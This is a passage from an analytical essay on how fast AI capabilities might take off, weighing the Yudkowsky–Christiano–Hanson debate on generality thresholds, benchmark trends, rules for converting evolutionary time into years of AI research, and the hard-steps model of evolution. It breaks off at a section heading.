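Some people go further and propose a generality threshold, a level beyond which a mind can in principle learn any concept or task. The wiki entry *general intelligence* extends Yudkowsky's example of the beaver that can't build a beehive by adding that a human can look at a dam and a hive and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends the most extreme version, in which a system either is generally intelligent or isn't, and no system below the threshold can transform the world.

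The science fiction writer Greg Egan thinks humans have already crossed such a line. He compares minds to computers. Once a computer can perform a few basic operations, it can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and storage. Egan suspects that other beings might likewise think faster or remember more than humans, but would use the same general-purpose tools. Patient humans with a very large notebook could eventually understand anything such beings said. The idea is known as his "General Intelligence Theorem", though nobody has proved it.

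If Egan is right, no AI can make a second leap of the kind that separated humans from apes. An AI could still make the first leap by crossing the same threshold. Speed and memory could also matter a great deal. A home computer from the 1980s can in principle do any calculation that a modern data centre can, but it might need longer than a human lifetime.

Yudkowsky doubts that humans are past every threshold of this kind, as he doubts it for communication. One reason is that a person can follow a line of thought without understanding it. Someone could spend a million years working through a superior mind's reasoning by hand, one step at a time, and might never understand any of it.

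Even if generality is a continuum with no threshold, the difference between humans and chimpanzees may need a special explanation, because a continuum can have a steep section. Incomes form a continuum, for example, but a lottery winner still jumps along it. *general intelligence* sets out one of the arguments against a threshold. In that argument, however capable a mind is, some problems will defeat it and yield only to a larger one, so generality is a continuum and the difference between humans and chimpanzees needs no special explanation.

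*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises a more serious doubt: generalising may just be very hard. People working in organisations or with computers come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but they still have blind spots. If it gets harder to widen a mind's range with each step, generality will come slowly and never be complete.

The threshold could also lie far below human ability. If it only requires combining a memory with some way of controlling what to do next, many animals crossed it long ago, and the later gains came from larger memories and better methods. Crossing a threshold need not bring immediate power. A child who has just learned to read can in principle read any book in her language, but will take years to read well.

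In Yudkowsky and Ngo, Yudkowsky adds that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth relationships. This supports his complaint that Christiano had merely assumed a smooth curve, but it doesn't show where a threshold is or how much would change there.

### What generality costs

Christiano accepts that generality may be very useful and argues that this makes a sudden jump less likely. In a passage from *Takeoff Speeds* that he and Yudkowsky discussed, he argues that if generality helps a lot, designers will build general systems as early as they can, even if those systems are slower or more expensive. The first general systems should therefore be too slow, expensive or weak to transform the world. He rejects the picture of early AI as a person with a handicap that slowly shrinks until, one day, the AI becomes fully general.

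Suppose the first AI that can learn any job costs $1,000 an hour to run, and the cost halves every year. At first it is worth using only for exceptionally valuable work. After five years it costs about $31 an hour and competes with many employees. The range of jobs worth giving it therefore grows gradually, even though the AI crossed the generality threshold in a single day.

Yudkowsky thought that progress could still be fast after a weak first version. An exciting result might persuade a company to spend 100 times as much on computing power. In the example, this would save it from waiting more than six years for costs to fall. The new system might also start with strengths that our ape ancestors lacked, since computers could already do exact arithmetic and write programs.

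The disagreement depends partly on how much money and hardware developers are holding back. A promising result can bring a hundredfold increase in resources overnight if the best-funded companies spend only a little on general systems, but not if developers already spend nearly all they can.

Christiano also wrote in 2018 that developers could probably already build a universal AI, one that would eventually learn anything, but that it would be too slow to be worth building. Yudkowsky could not see what this had to do with takeoff speed. If Christiano is right, AI is unlikely to become powerful suddenly at the point where it becomes universal, because developers can reach that point long before it is profitable.

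### Broad models with uneven abilities

Recent AI provides some evidence for a single general architecture. Developers once built separate programs to translate, recognise speech and answer questions. One kind of model, trained mostly by one method, now does all of these and also writes software. Hand-entered knowledge like Cyc's contributed little. But the models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so Hanson's emphasis on content was reasonable.

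In 2021 Yudkowsky called this generality "weirdly shallow". He thought GPT-3 could handle a wider variety of text problems than a chimpanzee but understood less deeply, because its training had stored a vast number of superficial patterns. AI has improved greatly since then. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks consider today's AI generally intelligent under a suitably clear definition. They also think any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, which is nearly the opposite of the all-or-nothing view.

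AI models have a general factor of their own. A model that does well on one benchmark (a standard test for AI) usually does well on others. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in benchmark scores among publicly available language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found one dominant dimension in 2025. It found a smaller dimension too, which separated models that were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile.

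The objection to the animal studies applies here too. Models differ enormously in how much computing power and data were used to train them. Even if every subject needed its own data and its own part of the network, a developer with a larger budget would buy more of everything, and the scores would rise together. The common factor therefore shows that abilities tend to advance together, but not that one mechanism produces them.

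AI models with strong overall scores also have strange gaps in their abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one subject, and makes errors that few people would make. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, not as a unified capacity. Such gaps are compatible with a common factor, because the factor is found by comparing AI models with one another. The models could all have the same odd profile by human standards and still improve together.

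### Unified designs and lumpy gains

A mind with one general architecture could improve suddenly or gradually, and so could a mind made of specialised tools. Yet both sides often treat a unified design as a reason to expect sudden progress.

| | Gains arrive smoothly | Gains arrive in lumps |
|---|---|---|
| One shared design | Most abilities rise together as computing power grows | Many unrelated abilities leap at once after one change |
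| Many separate tools | Abilities improve at different times, and the total rises steadily | One ability leaps alone, or a job becomes possible when its last missing tool arrives |

Yudkowsky expects a shared design that improves in large jumps, while Hanson expects separate tools that improve smoothly. Christiano's forecast of smooth progress doesn't require separate tools, because a shared design could also improve smoothly.

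Specialised tools can also produce sudden jumps in capability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is Yudkowsky's own example of a jump, but it could only play Go. He says it added only a little to earlier AI technology yet broke the trend in Go performance. A jump can also occur when a job needs many tools. If 19 of 20 essential tools work perfectly and the last is missing, the job is impossible until someone supplies it. This effect is weaker for AI as long as people can do the missing part.

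A shared design can produce steep progress without a jump. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, each of which uses a different skill and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The whole job succeeds 12 per cent of the time. Raising one skill to 99 per cent increases the job's success rate to only 13 per cent, but a better shared process that raises all 20 skills to 99 per cent increases it to 82 per cent. If the shared process improves gradually, the job's success rate also rises gradually, reaching 36 per cent when the skills are at 95 per cent and 54 per cent when they are at 97 per cent.

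GPT-3 shows how an average can hide such differences. Yudkowsky remarked that many things seemed to start working at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The full GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as GPT-2, and OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions. In its 2020 paper, average accuracy over dozens of tests rose fairly steadily with size, but accuracy on three-digit addition rose from less than 10 per cent in the version with 13 billion parameters to about 80 per cent in the full version, with 175 billion. Nobody tested a size in between, so even that increase may have been steep but continuous.

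### Telling the combinations apart

Developers could test whether AI has a shared design by training copies of one model on extra material from a single subject, such as chemistry, and giving control copies the same amount of general training. If the chemistry copies also improved at law and planning, the subjects would share something important. If they improved only at chemistry, the common factor in benchmark scores would mostly reflect the size of developers' budgets.

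When a new model seems to leap ahead, its developer could test whether the gain was lumpy, meaning that it came in one large step, by using the same method to train several versions between the old size and the new one. If capability rose gradually across those versions, the apparent leap came from the gap between releases. If the leap remained, or if one appeared when the design changed but the size did not, the gain was lumpy. Forecasters could then check whether scores on unrelated benchmarks jumped above their trends at the same time, and how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump represented. Simultaneous jumps on many benchmarks after one small change would be the closest thing in AI to what Yudkowsky thinks happened in human evolution.

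Biologists could make a similar comparison for humans. If most of the genetic changes that set human brains apart affected one process throughout the cortex, such as how long neurons keep forming connections in childhood, the difference between human and ape brains would look like a single improvement to a shared design. If the changes were scattered across many regions and functions, humans would look more like apes with a larger set of tools. Neither result would show how quickly the changes accumulated, which depends on when each gene variant spread.

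## Converting evolutionary time into years of AI development

Premise 4 is that AI will pass quickly through a change like the one that made humans powerful. The time since the split from chimpanzees is short compared with the 600 million years since animal brains appeared, but a forecaster needs an answer in months or years of AI research. There is no generally accepted rule for converting one to the other. The table gives the results of three possible rules as illustrations, not forecasts.

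| Rule | Calculation | Interval for AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | 6 million years out of 600 million is 1 per cent; AI research is 70 years old | About 8 months | AI researchers divide their time between the stages in the same proportions as evolution did |
| Hardware | Brains grew 3.5-fold; computing power used in training grows fivefold a year | About 9 months | Larger brains caused the gain, and training computation is equivalent to brain size |
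| Culture | Knowledge accumulated over hundreds of thousands of years | No fixed interval | AI would have to accumulate knowledge much as people did |

Eight or nine months would leave weaker AI almost no time to transform the economy, so the takeoff would probably be fast in Christiano's sense. But the two figures agree only by coincidence, and both change a lot when the assumptions change.

### What each rule assumes

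The share-of-time rule uses six million years, another common round figure for the time since the split. Using seven would make the interval ten months. The choice of starting point changes the result far more, even though the facts about AI stay the same. Yudkowsky dates the mouse-like ancestors of humans to about 50 million years ago. Six million years is 12 per cent of that, which converts to more than eight years of AI research. Starting from the first life, nearly four billion years ago, gives between five and six weeks.

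The rule also counts every year of research equally, although AI research now uses far more people and computers than it did in the 1950s. If computing power is a better measure of effort than time, and the total ever used on AI grows fivefold a year, the last 1 per cent of that total would take just over two days.

For the hardware rule, the growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which covers the leading language models since 2020. The range is fourfold to sixfold a year, so a 3.5-fold increase takes 8 to 11 months. Much of this growth comes from rising budgets. If spending stopped rising and developers relied on cheaper chips alone, the same increase would take about three years, since performance per dollar has recently improved by 49 per cent a year.

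Training computation is also a poor match for brain size, because it depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the network. Developers usually train larger networks on proportionately more data, so a network 3.5 times as large needs about 12 times as much computation. At the current rate of growth, training computation increases that much in 19 months.

A more serious problem is that this increase has already happened several times. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or more than seven successive 3.5-fold increases. AI has not made seven leaps as large as the one from apes to humans. A defender of the hardware rule would have to argue that a 3.5-fold increase produces such a leap only at a particular point, or only with the right algorithms. The rule could still be used to estimate how long the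 increase takes, but not when it would lead to a leap. Yudkowsky himself thought that algorithms made most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and the growth of computing power doesn't show how quickly researchers will find such algorithms.

If accumulated knowledge made humans powerful, the equivalent time for AI depends on how fast AIs can learn something, check it and pass it on. At 25 years to a generation, 300,000 years is 12,000 generations. If AI needed as many rounds of learning, each adding as much knowledge as a human generation did, the process would take about 16 months at an hour a round, 33 years at a day a round, or 6,000 years at six months a round. But AI trained on human writing has inherited much of what those generations learned, so it might need very few rounds.

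### The *Homo erectus* argument

Yudkowsky's own 2013 argument does not depend on an exact conversion. He supposed that engineers take 80 years to build an AI that is as intelligent as *Homo erectus* but still not clever enough to contribute much to its own development. He then asked whether it would be astonishing if they needed another 90 years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*.

Yudkowsky answered that it would. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus* and only about 1.8 million more to produce *Homo sapiens*. Under the share-of-time rule, engineers who needed 80 years for the first part would need about three months for the rest. Yudkowsky claimed only that the last part should not take longer than everything before it, not that it would be so quick.

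The argument rests on Yudkowsky's expectation that each stage will be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection. He expects this because engineers can picture a whole design, work backwards from a goal and fix problems before building anything. Natural selection can't aim at a distant design, so each step has to be useful in itself. He points out that natural selection has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, although wheels are very efficient. One of the exceptions is a molecule that helps cells store energy.

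Even if every stage is easier for engineers than it was for evolution, the relative difficulty of the stages may differ. A walker might take 20 hours over one stretch of road and one hour over the next, while a driver takes 50 minutes over each because the first is a motorway and the second a rough track. Yudkowsky himself accepted that *Homo erectus* might have been hard for evolution and *Homo sapiens* easy, while engineers might find them about equally hard.

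He thought this was possible but unlikely, because nobody had evidence for such an irregularity. He also argued that anyone who could build *Homo erectus* would already have built nearly all of a human brain, including the cortex and the systems for recognising objects, so it would be odd if they then struggled with the rest.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined a visitor from the future telling him that the two stages had taken equally long after all. He would infer that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, using methods that did not extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. Chess programs had already surpassed people in this way.

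This footnote greatly limits the argument, which applies to an AI that works like a hominin brain but much less to one that merely performs as well as a hominin on certain tasks. The second kind could be slower or faster to reach the human level. Yudkowsky noted that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be exceptionally good at programming, and so able to improve itself.

### Human skills in a different order

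AI has acquired skills in a very different order from evolution. Human ancestors could see, climb and handle objects for millions of years before anyone could talk, and people invented chess and formal mathematics only recently. Computers could do arithmetic from the beginning, and one beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, a skill that was useless for almost anything else. Language models start with language, and they could write fluently while robots were still clumsy with everyday objects.

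The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this reversal in the 1980s. He thought that seeing and moving feel easy because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting them, whereas abstract thought feels hard because it is new. On his account, engineers should find the old skills harder.

Moravec's explanation supports part of Yudkowsky's assumption, since a skill that evolved quickly should also be relatively quick to engineer. But it undermines the timetable. If engineers can build the newest human skills without first building the older ones, AI could write essays and prove theorems before it could match an ape at moving through a forest. Engineers would then never have a complete ape-level mind that lacked only the small final addition.

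### From mouse to Einstein

The share-of-time rule and the *Homo erectus* argument both assume that minds can be arranged in a single order. Yudkowsky drew such an order in *My Childhood Role Model* as a horizontal line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. People normally deal only with other people, so the gap between the village idiot and Einstein seems to them like nearly the whole scale. Yet both have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was Einstein. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

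Yudkowsky later explained why AI seemed to be making no progress by using a longer scale, which runs from a rock through a bacterium, a spider and a lizard to a human. Someone who knows only the human part of the scale sees no progress until AI reaches the bottom of that part.

Bostrom adopted the picture in *Superintelligence* and applied it to the timing of AI development in a talk quoted by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge. He imagined AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more still to reach that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later", it would surpass Ed Witten, a leading physicist.

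The timetable doesn't follow from the diagram, because the diagram shows how similar two brains' designs are, not how much work it takes to get from one level of ability to the next. Slate Star Codex summarises Yudkowsky as arguing that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is far larger than the one between an average person and Einstein on any objective measure, including brain structure and performance on various tasks. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes the claim about performance, citing a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, and a mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Some of this variation may come from training or motivation rather than intelligence.

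The time that machines took to cross the human range is more direct evidence. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to go from modest amateur to world champion level. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Go programs reached beginner level within 19 years of the first attempt and then took more than 30 years to surpass the best players. Crossing the human range in Go therefore took longer than reaching it, which is the reverse of Bostrom's timetable.

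Image recognition fits his view better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person at classifying photographs, and then 3 years to match a trained one. Three years is still much longer than a few moments. All these cases are narrow tasks, and general intelligence might behave differently.

The single scale seems to imply that AI would not spend years being employable but limited, and would be superhuman before anyone noticed it was nearly human. Grace described this implication before rejecting it. Language models have since spent several years doing useful but limited work. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, but said it was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. Seven per cent is about five years, far longer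 than the eight months the share-of-time rule allows for the whole distance from ape to human.

Defenders of the picture can reply that language models are a special case because they learn from human writing, which brings them close to human ability quickly but helps less with going beyond it. An AI that learned mainly from its own experience might cross the human range much faster. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the speed depend on how the AI learns, which we can't infer from evolutionary dates.

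### One scale for uneven abilities

Current AI systems are also hard to place on the line. Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, described asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. The same model could program in several computer languages and write in dozens of human ones. Expertium could not imagine a person with that mix of abilities, and concluded that no one-dimensional scale could hold both people and AI.

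Individual failures like this one are weak evidence because they soon go out of date. A reader reported that a newer model had passed the test. Another thought the test was unfair, since language models process text in fragments that don't correspond to words. But AI's abilities are still uneven. It can now solve research-level mathematics problems and still fail at some tasks most people find simple.

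An overall score hides this unevenness, and it depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose an AI scores 95 in mathematics and 30 on everyday tasks, while a person scores 30 and 80. With equal weights, the AI is ahead by 62.5 to 55. If everyday tasks count three times as much, the person is ahead by 67.5 to 46.25. The same problem arises when comparing humans with other animals. As one of Expertium's readers pointed out, a chimpanzee would probably beat an athletic human at choosing a route through the trees.

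Uneven progress can also make the whole transition slow, even if Yudkowsky is right that the human range is narrow. If AI reached the bottom of the human range in a new skill each year, and the top of it a year later, it would take ten years to cross the range in ten skills, even though each skill took only one year.

Another reader defended the single scale as a rough summary, arguing that the order in which AI gains particular skills may not matter much if it goes from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. Expertium still thought the scale described such a change poorly. The order does matter for the conversion rules, because they use the time from ape level to human level. An AI that is past human level in some skills and below ape level in others has no single date for reaching either level, so forecasters can measure the interval only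 for a particular skill or job.

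## How our own existence biases the evidence

Every rule for converting evolutionary dates into years of AI research treats the time evolution took as a fair guide to how hard the work was. That guide may be badly biased, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study their fossils. People would find intelligence in their own past even if it arose on only one in a trillion planets with life. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect.

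In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, the researcher Carl Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. Scientists could live on a planet without sonar, so its presence on Earth suggests that it isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. We can't infer the same about intelligence, because any planet with scientists must have it, however hard it is to evolve.

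Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, ask whether evidence from Earth can show if most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

The answer affects how much an engineer would have to search to repeat evolution's result by brute force. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of all animals' nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. A good engineer could avoid much of this work. But if evolution succeeded only because it ran on an enormous number of planets, even the higher figure is far too low.

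### Two assumptions about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You find that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist, or of some chosen group of them. Everyone has a number of 10 or lower after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so having such a number favours heads by 100 to 1.

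Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories with more observers. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and learning your room number only brings the odds back to even.

Under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, but under self-indication it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it does, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours, and self-indication shifts the odds towards easy evolution by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one.

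The self-indication assumption doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Humans appeared late in Earth's history and have seen no sign of aliens. If civilisations arose early on nearly every planet, few observers would be in that position.

The assumption has strange consequences elsewhere. Anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that we live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that the assumption would support any bizarre theory that proposed a large enough population. Someone willing to accept these consequences can largely ignore the selection effect, but everyone else needs evidence that isn't distorted by it.

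### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages acquire the same ability independently, provides some evidence of this kind. Because we exist, whatever human intelligence required must have evolved at least once, but it did not have to evolve again in a separate lineage.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

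A second case of intelligence evolving can be strong evidence about how long it usually takes. As a rough calculation, suppose crow-level intelligence takes a billion years to evolve on average once simple nervous systems exist. A given separate lineage then has a 39 per cent chance of acquiring it within 500 million years. If the average wait were 1,000 billion years, the chance would be 0.05 per cent. Finding crow-level intelligence in one lineage outside our own therefore favours the shorter wait by nearly 800 to 1.

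Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge gaps in this evidence. An octopus may think in a way that evolution could never have extended to the human level. These animals may also all have inherited the same lucky trait from their common ancestor. Many lineages evolved eyes, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor could likewise have been both essential to intelligence and extremely improbable.

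No other surviving lineage has reached the human level. The first species to reach it may have prevented others from doing so, but convergent evolution still can't show that the last stage was easy. Shulman's slides therefore leave open the possibility that human intelligence was a very unlikely step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. If it wasn't, either the human level is fairly easy to reach from there, or the common ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to build on.

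### Why hard steps look alike

The timing of evolution provides a second check. In 1983 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable, that would be an odd coincidence, since habitability depends on the lifetime of the planet's star, which has little to do with biology. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so most planets become uninhabitable first, and on the few where intelligence does evolve, it tends to appear late.

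He attributed the long wait to what researchers now call hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions that would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. These may include the origin of life and the origin of eukaryotic cells, the complex cells that make up all animals and plants.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, worked out what a lucky planet's history should look like, using an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. In the example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the two easiest locks open quickly, as expected, but the other three each take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours. If one of the hard locks took a million years on average, the times in successful attempts would be much the same.

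This happens because a very hard lock is almost equally likely to open at any moment of the hour. Its difficulty affects how many people succeed but hardly changes when they do. With just two locks that take 10 and 100 hours on average, about one person in 2,000 opens both within an hour. If the second lock took 1,000 hours on average, about one in 20,000 would, but their times would follow the same pattern.

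On a planet that completes *n* hard steps in a habitable period of length *T*, the completion times are therefore like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. These points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, counting the time left over at the end, and the average gap is *T*/(*n* + 1). For the first gap to be longer than *x*, all *n* points must miss the first stretch of length *x*, and each does so with probability 1 − *x*/*T*. The other gaps follow the same rule, so:

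chance that a given gap is shorter than *x* = 1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ

The time left gives an estimate of *n*. The brightening Sun will probably make the Earth unfit for complex life in about a billion years. If the whole habitable period is five billion years, four hard steps would give an average gap of about a billion years, which matches the time left.

Carter first allowed for only one or two hard steps because he expected the Earth to stay habitable much longer. He later raised the number to five or six (*Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, 2007). Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as Earth did. Observation selection can therefore hide a handful of extremely unlikely steps, but not hundreds.

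### Whether the last step to humans was hard

Yudkowsky used this result to argue that evolution had "smooth sailing" from chimpanzee-level intelligence to humans. He thought the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short to plausibly contain a hard step, and that even the fifty million years since our mouse-like ancestors probably didn't contain one.

The table shows a test of this with five hard steps in five billion years, assuming that human intelligence was the last step. For each interval, it lists how often the gap before the last step would be that short. The date of six million years ago for the chimpanzee split comes from Shulman and Bostrom.

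| When the wait for the last step began | Million years ago | Chance of a gap this short |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | 4.2 | 0.4% |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 | 0.6% |
| Mouse-like ancestors | 50 | 5% |
| Land vertebrates | 340 | 30% |
| Complex animals | 600 | 47% |
| Eukaryotes | 1,700 | 87% |

Yudkowsky's inference holds if the wait began with *Australopithecus*. It would have begun then if the appearance of *Australopithecus* was itself a hard step, or if no earlier animal could have taken the next hard step. Even in the second case, evolution would have had another billion years to produce humans, and the chance of it doing so within the first 4.2 million years would again be about 0.4 per cent.

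The chimpanzee split is only the point when our lineage separated from that of our nearest surviving relatives, and the fossils don't show that any wait for human intelligence began then. If chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas had all died out, our nearest surviving relative would be the orangutan, and human intelligence would appear to have had about twice as long to evolve, although our own ancestry would be the same.

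Suppose instead that the previous hard step was the origin of complex animals, and that many kinds of animal could have evolved human-level intelligence. That intelligence then took 600 million years to evolve, which is not an unusually short gap between hard steps. Whichever lineage evolved it would have done so after splitting from its nearest living relatives, because those relatives don't have it.

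For this reason, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the split from chimpanzees, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that there had been none. The timing makes it very unlikely that the human mind needed several separate, extraordinarily lucky events in the past six million years, but it does not rule out one. Shulman's hard step from ape or crow level therefore remains possible.

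Language is one candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky, who think human language depends on an ability to combine two items into one and then combine the result with others. If this ability required a particular set of mutations, each useless alone, it might almost never evolve. Other researchers think selection improved language gradually, as it did the eye.

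Even the limit of one hard step holds only if earlier progress lasts until the next step happens, however long that takes. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, found that hard steps can happen quickly or in clusters if catastrophes undo earlier progress or lineages reach dead ends. For example, if apes like *Australopithecus* evolved now and then, each kind died out after three million years, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of producing humans, any kind that succeeded would do so within three million years, however unlikely its success was.

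Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that if many different self-improving AI systems all got stuck at about the same point below the level of a mouse, the obstacle might be a single hard step, and the first AI to get past it could then progress easily. He had little confidence in this warning. If the last hard step came between apes and humans, the same warning would apply to AI systems that got stuck at the level of an ape.

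### The dispute over hard steps

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical model of up to four transitions: the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They began by treating every order of magnitude of each transition's average waiting time as equally plausible, from the time a bacterium takes to divide to ten billion billion years.

In a version of the model with three steps (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), this starting assumption gave a 27 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of completing all three. Adding the actual dates to the model lowered that probability to 0.2 per cent.

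The dates rule out very short waits but fit a long wait almost as well as an astronomically long one. The strength of the result therefore depends on how probable we thought extremely long waits were before considering the dates. If no average wait could exceed about 40 billion years, there would be a 10 per cent probability that planets like Earth succeed more than one time in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unreasonably strict, but nobody knows enough about how these transitions happened to justify any particular limit.

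Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. All eight published lists of proposed hard steps they surveyed include *Homo sapiens*, and researchers usually choose candidates that seem to have evolved only once. But Mills and colleagues argue that an innovation can look unique because other lineages that had it died out, or because the first to acquire it prevented others from evolving it. They think human-like intelligence might even have evolved several times among hominins.

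Mills and colleagues also explain the late arrival of humans without appealing to luck. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

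A late start weakens Carter's argument from timing, but it doesn't show that human intelligence was easy to evolve. Suppose evolution could first have produced humans 400 million years ago and has another billion years left. If the average wait were 400 million years, humans would be only about 1.3 times as likely to appear now as they would be if the step were extremely hard but had happened to succeed within those 1.4 billion years. The timing alone is therefore very weak evidence about which of these is true.

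Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried something similar by allowing intelligence to evolve only after vertebrates reached land. Short waits became more probable, but they still found a probability of over 60 per cent that a planet had less than one chance in a trillion of producing intelligent life.

The even spacing of the usual candidates is weaker support for hard steps than it first appears. Mills and colleagues list the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, complex animals and humans. These are 840 million years apart on average, close to the 833 million expected for five hard steps in five billion years. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average over many planets. The shortest gap between the candidates is 500 to 600 million years, and only about 8 per cent of successful planets would have all four gaps longer than 500 million. Some researchers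 have also used even spacing to choose candidates, which partly explains why their lists are regular.

In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) defends a version of the model that accounts for the changing environment. He argues that a hard step can start a planet-wide transformation that takes hundreds of millions of years. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and eukaryotes evolved more than a billion years before large animals. Allowing for these delays reduces his estimate to two or three hard steps. If photosynthesis and eukaryotes are two of them, at most one remains, which could be human intelligence, complex animals or the origin of life.

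### Difficulty and returns

The selection effect mainly distorts estimates of how hard human-level intelligence is to reach. The takeoff argument depends more on how much each improvement in thinking achieved. The evidence for that is less biased, because observers could have existed whether hominin brains tripled in three million years or thirty million, and whether farming began 300,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared or a million years after.

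Some bias remains, because a species as clever as humans that never got beyond foraging would not study evolution. We were therefore bound to find that intelligence and culture had, at least once, brought large enough returns to produce science, but not that they had done so at any particular speed.

A hard step between apes and humans could also support the argument's second premise, since a rare but small change to the brain might have had an enormous effect. But it would weaken the fourth premise, because AI developers cannot count on quickly finding a change that evolution almost never finds. They may not need to rediscover it, however. If the hard step was language, AI systems have already learned to use it by training on human writing.

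## How much a single case can support

Our own existence biases the evidence from human evolution, but even without that bias we would have only one case. The argument's fifth premise is that one case is enough to learn from, and whether that is true depends on what we want to learn.

One case can refute a claim about what always happens. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so a large gain in thinking ability does not always require a hundred times more hardware. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, so more neurons do not always make an animal smarter.

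One case is much weaker evidence about how often something happens. Suppose we have no idea how often a new kind of intelligence brings a jump in capability, so we treat every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If we pick one case at random and find a jump, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true frequency lies between 16 and 99 per cent. That range rules out very little, and the human case was not picked at random.

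### Weighing the human record

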